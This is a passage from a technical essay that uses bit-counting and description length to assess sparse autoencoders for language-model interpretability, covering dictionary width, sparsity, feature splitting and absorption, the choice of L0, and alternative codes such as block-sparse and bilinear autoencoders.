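4. Measure how often each feature takes each rounded value, and add up the entropies.
5. Keep the autoencoder with the smallest total.

Their only trained example uses handwritten digits from MNIST, not a language model. With many active features and a narrow dictionary, the features were small fragments of digits, and most of the bits went to encoding their values. With few active features and a wide dictionary, the features looked like whole digits from the training set, and naming them took many bits. The shortest description lay in between, with features that looked like pen strokes. This resembles what Hinton and Zemel found with curves. However, the features were judged by eye, on a data set where strokes are an obvious answer, so the result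 is weak evidence about activations whose parts nobody knows in advance.

### Width against sparsity

A count with realistic sizes shows how the trade works. If the number of active features is fixed, naming k of D takes log₂ of the number of ways to choose k things from D. With 8 bits per value, the bits per token are:

| Features | Active | Naming them | Values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 32 | 330 | 256 | 586 |
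| 32,768 | 32 | 362 | 256 | 618 |
| 32,768 | 31 | 352 | 248 | 600 |
| 32,768 | 30 | 342 | 240 | 582 |

Doubling the dictionary size adds one bit for each of the 32 active features, or 32 bits in total. Each active feature that the larger dictionary makes unnecessary saves about 18 bits, so doubling shortens the description only if the larger dictionary can reconstruct the activations equally well with at least two fewer active features. If dictionaries were judged by L0, which counts only active features, removing even one would justify the doubling. The same would be true of each further doubling, until the dictionary was a list of memorised activations.

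The count leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary. For GPT-2 small, 16,384 directions of 768 numbers at 8 bits take 101 million bits, and doubling the width adds as many again. The saving of 4 bits per token offsets those added bits after 25 million tokens. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with 16,384 features and about 32 active on 100 million tokens from this model. Spread over those tokens, the dictionary adds about one bit per token.

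It also leaves out the remaining error, which matters more. If the sender also transmitted this error, using a Gaussian code fitted to its size, a squared error 1% larger would take 5.5 more bits over the 768 numbers, more than cancelling the 4 bits saved. Comparing autoencoders at "the same" error therefore works only if their errors are very close.

### Splitting and absorption

Wider dictionaries often replace one feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call *feature splitting*. In an example from *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a punctuation feature splits into separate features for commas, periods and question marks, leaving no feature for punctuation in general.

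Ayonrinde and colleagues explain part of this with two on-off concepts, A and B. An autoencoder can represent them with two features, or with three that are never active together: one for A alone, one for B alone, and one for both. The second arrangement always has fewer active features, but it doesn't always have the shorter code. If each concept is present on 10% of tokens and the two are independent, two features take 0.938 bits per token and three take 0.954. If the concepts instead occur together on 5% of tokens, two features still take 0.938 bits but three take only 0.859, so a separate feature for the combination shortens the code.

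This counts as a success for description length over sparsity, but the difference comes only from coding each feature separately, as in the earlier example of strokes.

*Feature absorption*, which Chanin and colleagues identified in 2024, is harder to justify. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) illustrates it with India and Asia. Anything about India is also about Asia, so an autoencoder can use one fewer active feature for text about India by learning "India" and "Asia except India". Somebody who inspects the second feature will see many Asian examples, label it "Asia", and miss the exception. To find such exceptions, researchers train a simple classifier on the activations, such as one that recognises words beginning with S. They then look for words that the classifier gets right but that don't activate the usual "begins with S" feature,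 and check whether another feature supplies the missing direction.

To see whether counting bits would prevent this, we can use another pair from Ayonrinde and colleagues, "animal" and "bird". Suppose that 20% of tokens concern animals and 5% concern birds.

| Arrangement | Active features | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Both features active for a bird, coded separately | 0.25 | 1.008 |
| "Bird", and "animal" for other animals only | 0.20 | 0.896 |
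| Both active for a bird, with "bird" coded only when "animal" is on | 0.25 | 0.884 |

With separate coding, absorption gives a description that is both shorter and sparser. Only the third row, which builds the hierarchy into the code, gives the shortest description without absorption, and Ayonrinde and colleagues recommend such codes for this reason. But their features are either on or off. If every active feature also needs 8 bits for its value, the third arrangement takes about 0.39 bits more than the second, so absorption again gives the shorter description unless the extra value improves the reconstruction.

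Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when a related merger happens, although they use "absorption" for the case where the general feature replaces the specific ones. Suppose k related concepts are active, and each adds a part of its own, of size α, to what they share. Giving each one a feature costs λk. Using the shared direction alone costs λ but leaves a squared error of kα². The shared direction is therefore cheaper when

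λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With three concepts and α = 0.5, that happens above λ = 0.375. On artificial data, the switch occurred within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings. So a penalty on active features can erase specific concepts or leave gaps in general ones, depending on its strength and how the concepts overlap.

### Too few active features

Researchers choose the number of active features and usually accept any reasonably low value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that there is a correct value and that most people set it too low.

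They made artificial activations from five directions, each present 40% of the time, so two were present on average. The first direction tended to occur with the other four. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 found all five. They started another autoencoder at the correct solution with an L0 of 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution by adding a component of the first direction to each of the features for the other four. When the first direction tended to be absent while the others were present, the added component was negative. They suggest that a language model feature for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative component of the Harry Potter direction.

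A feature that also supplies the average contribution of its usual companion reduces the error on inputs where the sparsity limit keeps the companion off. In a larger test with 50 directions, of which 11 are present on average, they allowed only 5 active features. The true directions gave a squared error of 4.88, while the trained autoencoder's mixed ones gave 2.73. They prove that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. Comparing methods by their error at equal sparsity, as most papers do, would then reject the true dictionary.

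Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that description length can't choose L0 for a given width, because the procedure needs autoencoders with nearly equal errors. That is a fair objection to the procedure, but it doesn't apply to a description length that includes the residual. In the larger test, 11 active features take 123 bits at 8 bits per value and 5 take 61. If the residual is spread evenly over the 50 directions, reducing its squared error to about a sixth uses up the 62-bit difference. For a closer copy than that, the description with 11 features is shorter. The choice therefore depends on the error tolerance, which someone still has to set.

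For real language models, they propose detecting mixing without knowing the true features, by measuring the average similarity between feature directions. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, two small language models, this similarity jumped when L0 fell much below about 200. Classifiers that use only a few features also did best near 200. Many published autoencoders have an L0 below 100. With 32,768 features and 8 bits per value, describing 200 active features takes about 3,350 bits, almost six times as many as describing 30 active features. I find the case against very low L0 convincing. The best value is less certain, because on one Gemma layer the similarity stayed almost flat over a wide range of L0.

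### Which features are real?

Leask and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders do not find the canonical units that one correct dictionary would contain. If such a dictionary existed, autoencoders trained in different ways should converge on it. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Leask and colleagues found that a single feature can often be approximated by a sparse mixture of more basic "meta-latents".

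Counting bits suggests why no level is the natural place to stop. Sending a direction of 768 numbers at 8 bits each takes 6,144 bits, while describing it as a mixture of 4 out of 2,000 simpler directions takes about 71, if the approximation is good enough. Building entries from shared parts therefore shortens the dictionary, but the message for each token is shorter when one entry covers a whole combination. The best balance depends on the number of tokens to describe, which is not a property of the language model.

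Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, measured the disagreement for a different kind of autoencoder, described below. When they changed only the strength of the sparsity penalty, individual features agreed by 15% to 50%, but the space that the features spanned together agreed by more than 90% for similar penalties. The autoencoders therefore preserved nearly the same space while dividing it into different features, much as a round Gaussian prior allows any rotation of the latent variables.

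Some dictionaries also contain duplicates. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, tested more than 600 autoencoders and ranked each one's features by their average share of the total activation. The most active quarter typically had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates per feature as the average. They were also slightly harder to interpret. Given a description of one of these features, a language model correctly ranked three texts by how strongly they activated it 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the other features.

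Zhang and Wang describe a pattern they call *feature sharding*. In an autoencoder for the small model Pythia-160M, one feature was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They were active on 316 and 57 tokens and overlapped on only 7, yet their directions were similar, and adding either one made the model more likely to produce the same next word. Such a split does not raise L0, because only one of the two features is almost always active at a time, but it can lengthen the description. If the two directions were identical, specifying which feature was active would take about 0.62 bits each time without improving the reconstruction, so merging them would shorten the description.

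A feature may also look clear and still miss much of what its label covers. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts like those that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature responded. In an autoencoder with a million features, 82 of 1,347 highly interpretable features (6%) responded to half of the new texts or fewer. Most did better, but the tests excluded about four fifths of the sample because those features were too rare or failed on shortened versions of their own examples. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries got wider. Bad test texts don't explain the failures, since human judges who compared the failed texts with a feature's real examples rated 79% indistinguishable, against 83% for genuine examples.

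Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tested which features of an autoencoder for Pythia-70M help tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The test, called *knockoffs*, makes an artificial copy of each feature that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection to whether a review is positive. A feature passes if it predicts this sufficiently better than its copy does. Of the 512 most active features, 129 passed, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries.

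The test is better evidence about sentiment than about the dictionary, because a feature for dates or legal language would fail it and could still be real. It therefore doesn't establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of features are noise or spurious correlations. The test also treats the activations as Gaussian, although sparse activations are mostly zero.

### Changing the code

Several of these failures come from the code that the designer chose, so it makes sense to try others.

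A *variational sparse autoencoder* makes the hidden activations random, as in a variational autoencoder, so that training minimises free energy instead of a proxy such as an L1 penalty. The prior must be chosen with care, because under the usual Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1, a feature that must stay near zero, say with a standard deviation of 0.1, takes 2.6 bits to encode even when it is off. With 16,384 features and 32 active, the inactive ones would take about 43,000 bits.

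A better prior puts most of its probability exactly at zero and spreads the rest over a range of values. If each feature is on with probability 1/512, specifying which features are on takes 334 bits per token on average, close to the 330 in the table. If each active value takes a net 3.33 bits, as in the earlier Gaussian example, instead of the fixed 8, the total is about 441 bits. But the prior still treats the features as independent, so the incentive for absorption remains.

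Fel and colleagues use a *block-sparse* autoencoder, which arranges its directions in blocks, so the sender names whole blocks instead of single directions. Naming 32 active directions out of 16,384 takes 330 bits. If the directions come in blocks of four, naming 8 blocks out of 4,096 takes 81 bits. This leaves less freedom, because directions from different blocks can't be combined at will.

This suits concepts that vary continuously. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, researchers had found a set of neurons that each respond to curves of a particular orientation. Ordinary sparse autoencoders also divided the orientations among many features, whereas a single block covered all of them and represented the orientation by position inside the block. Zemel and Hinton's population code had saved bits for the same reason.

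Fel and colleagues also made the most complete count of bits. For activations of DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, they added up the bits needed to identify the blocks and to encode the values, the residual down to a set tolerance, and the dictionary. They based the tolerance on performance in visual tasks. Recognising and outlining objects hardly suffered when 20% of the variance was lost, while judging depth needed about 90% of it. For one of their three designs, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions at every width and sparsity they tried. For another, the best size was one to three dimensions, and they describe the minima as shallow. Blocks allowed up to 16 dimensions typically used about three. On artificial data with known curved parts, blocks recovered 93% to 97% of each part's variance, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

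The rotation problem reappears inside each block, so the count of bits can identify a block but not its axes.

Dooms and colleagues use curved features. In their *bilinear autoencoder*, a hidden activation is a weighted sum of squared projections of x, so a feature can respond to a region shaped like an ellipsoid instead of everything on one side of a plane. The decoder reconstructs the products of all pairs of numbers in x. These products are the same for x and −x, so recovering x exactly would take one more bit for the sign. On the 0.8-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen 3.5, features that combined several projections reconstructed better than features with one, and unrestricted features did better still. Most of the combined features needed at most about five dimensions.

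Dooms and colleagues point out that the description length of such features is well defined from their weights alone, which is rare for nonlinear networks, but they did not compute it. More flexible features always reconstruct at least as well when training succeeds, so these results don't yet show that curved features give a shorter description.

### From activations to computation

All these methods describe the language model's states, and a shorter description of those states is not necessarily a better description of what the model does with them.

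Squared error treats all directions alike. Deshpande proves that two reconstructions with the same squared error and the same number of active features can preserve different information, so that a classifier fitted to one does better than a classifier fitted to the other. He then trained autoencoders on GPT-2 small to preserve the predictions of such classifiers in general. The distortion of those predictions fell by 10.6% to 11.4% without increasing squared error. But when the reconstructions replaced GPT-2's activations, the model did worse on a standard test of completing a sentence with the right name. A reconstruction can preserve information in a form that the later layers don't use. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow the tolerance to be set by the language model's predictions, which addresses this problem more directly than any measure of squared error.

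A more basic problem is that the activations have much shorter descriptions. The activations at a token depend only on the text up to that point, so a receiver who has GPT-2 can recompute them exactly from the text. Naming a token from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 takes at most 15.6 bits, compared with 1,405 for the sparse code. This description is far shorter but explains nothing, because the receiver has to run the network we wanted to understand. The sparse code is valuable as an explanation because its decoder is only allowed to add up directions, and that requirement comes from what people find readable. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly uses the number of bits to measure how concise an explanation of the activations is, and puts each feature's meaning into words in a separate step. The counts above don't include the bits needed for those words.

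*Parameter decomposition* looks for a short description of the weights instead. It trains a set of components so that they add up to the network's weights, a few of them are enough to reproduce the network's output on any one input, and each is simple. For example, a matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns has 589,824 entries, but a component that maps one input direction to one output direction takes only 1,536 numbers. The description length for an input is the number of bits needed to name the components in use and to describe them.

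Decomposing the weights into simple components comes closer to describing the computation, because one can remove the supposedly unnecessary components and check whether the output stays the same. The test for a sparse autoencoder replaces a state but doesn't show how the network arrived at it. Requiring the components to add up to the right weights is not enough to determine them, since any matrix of this size is a sum of 768 such components, usually in infinitely many ways. The choice among these sums again depends on code length, and also on which inputs the researcher tests and how large a difference in the output counts as a change.
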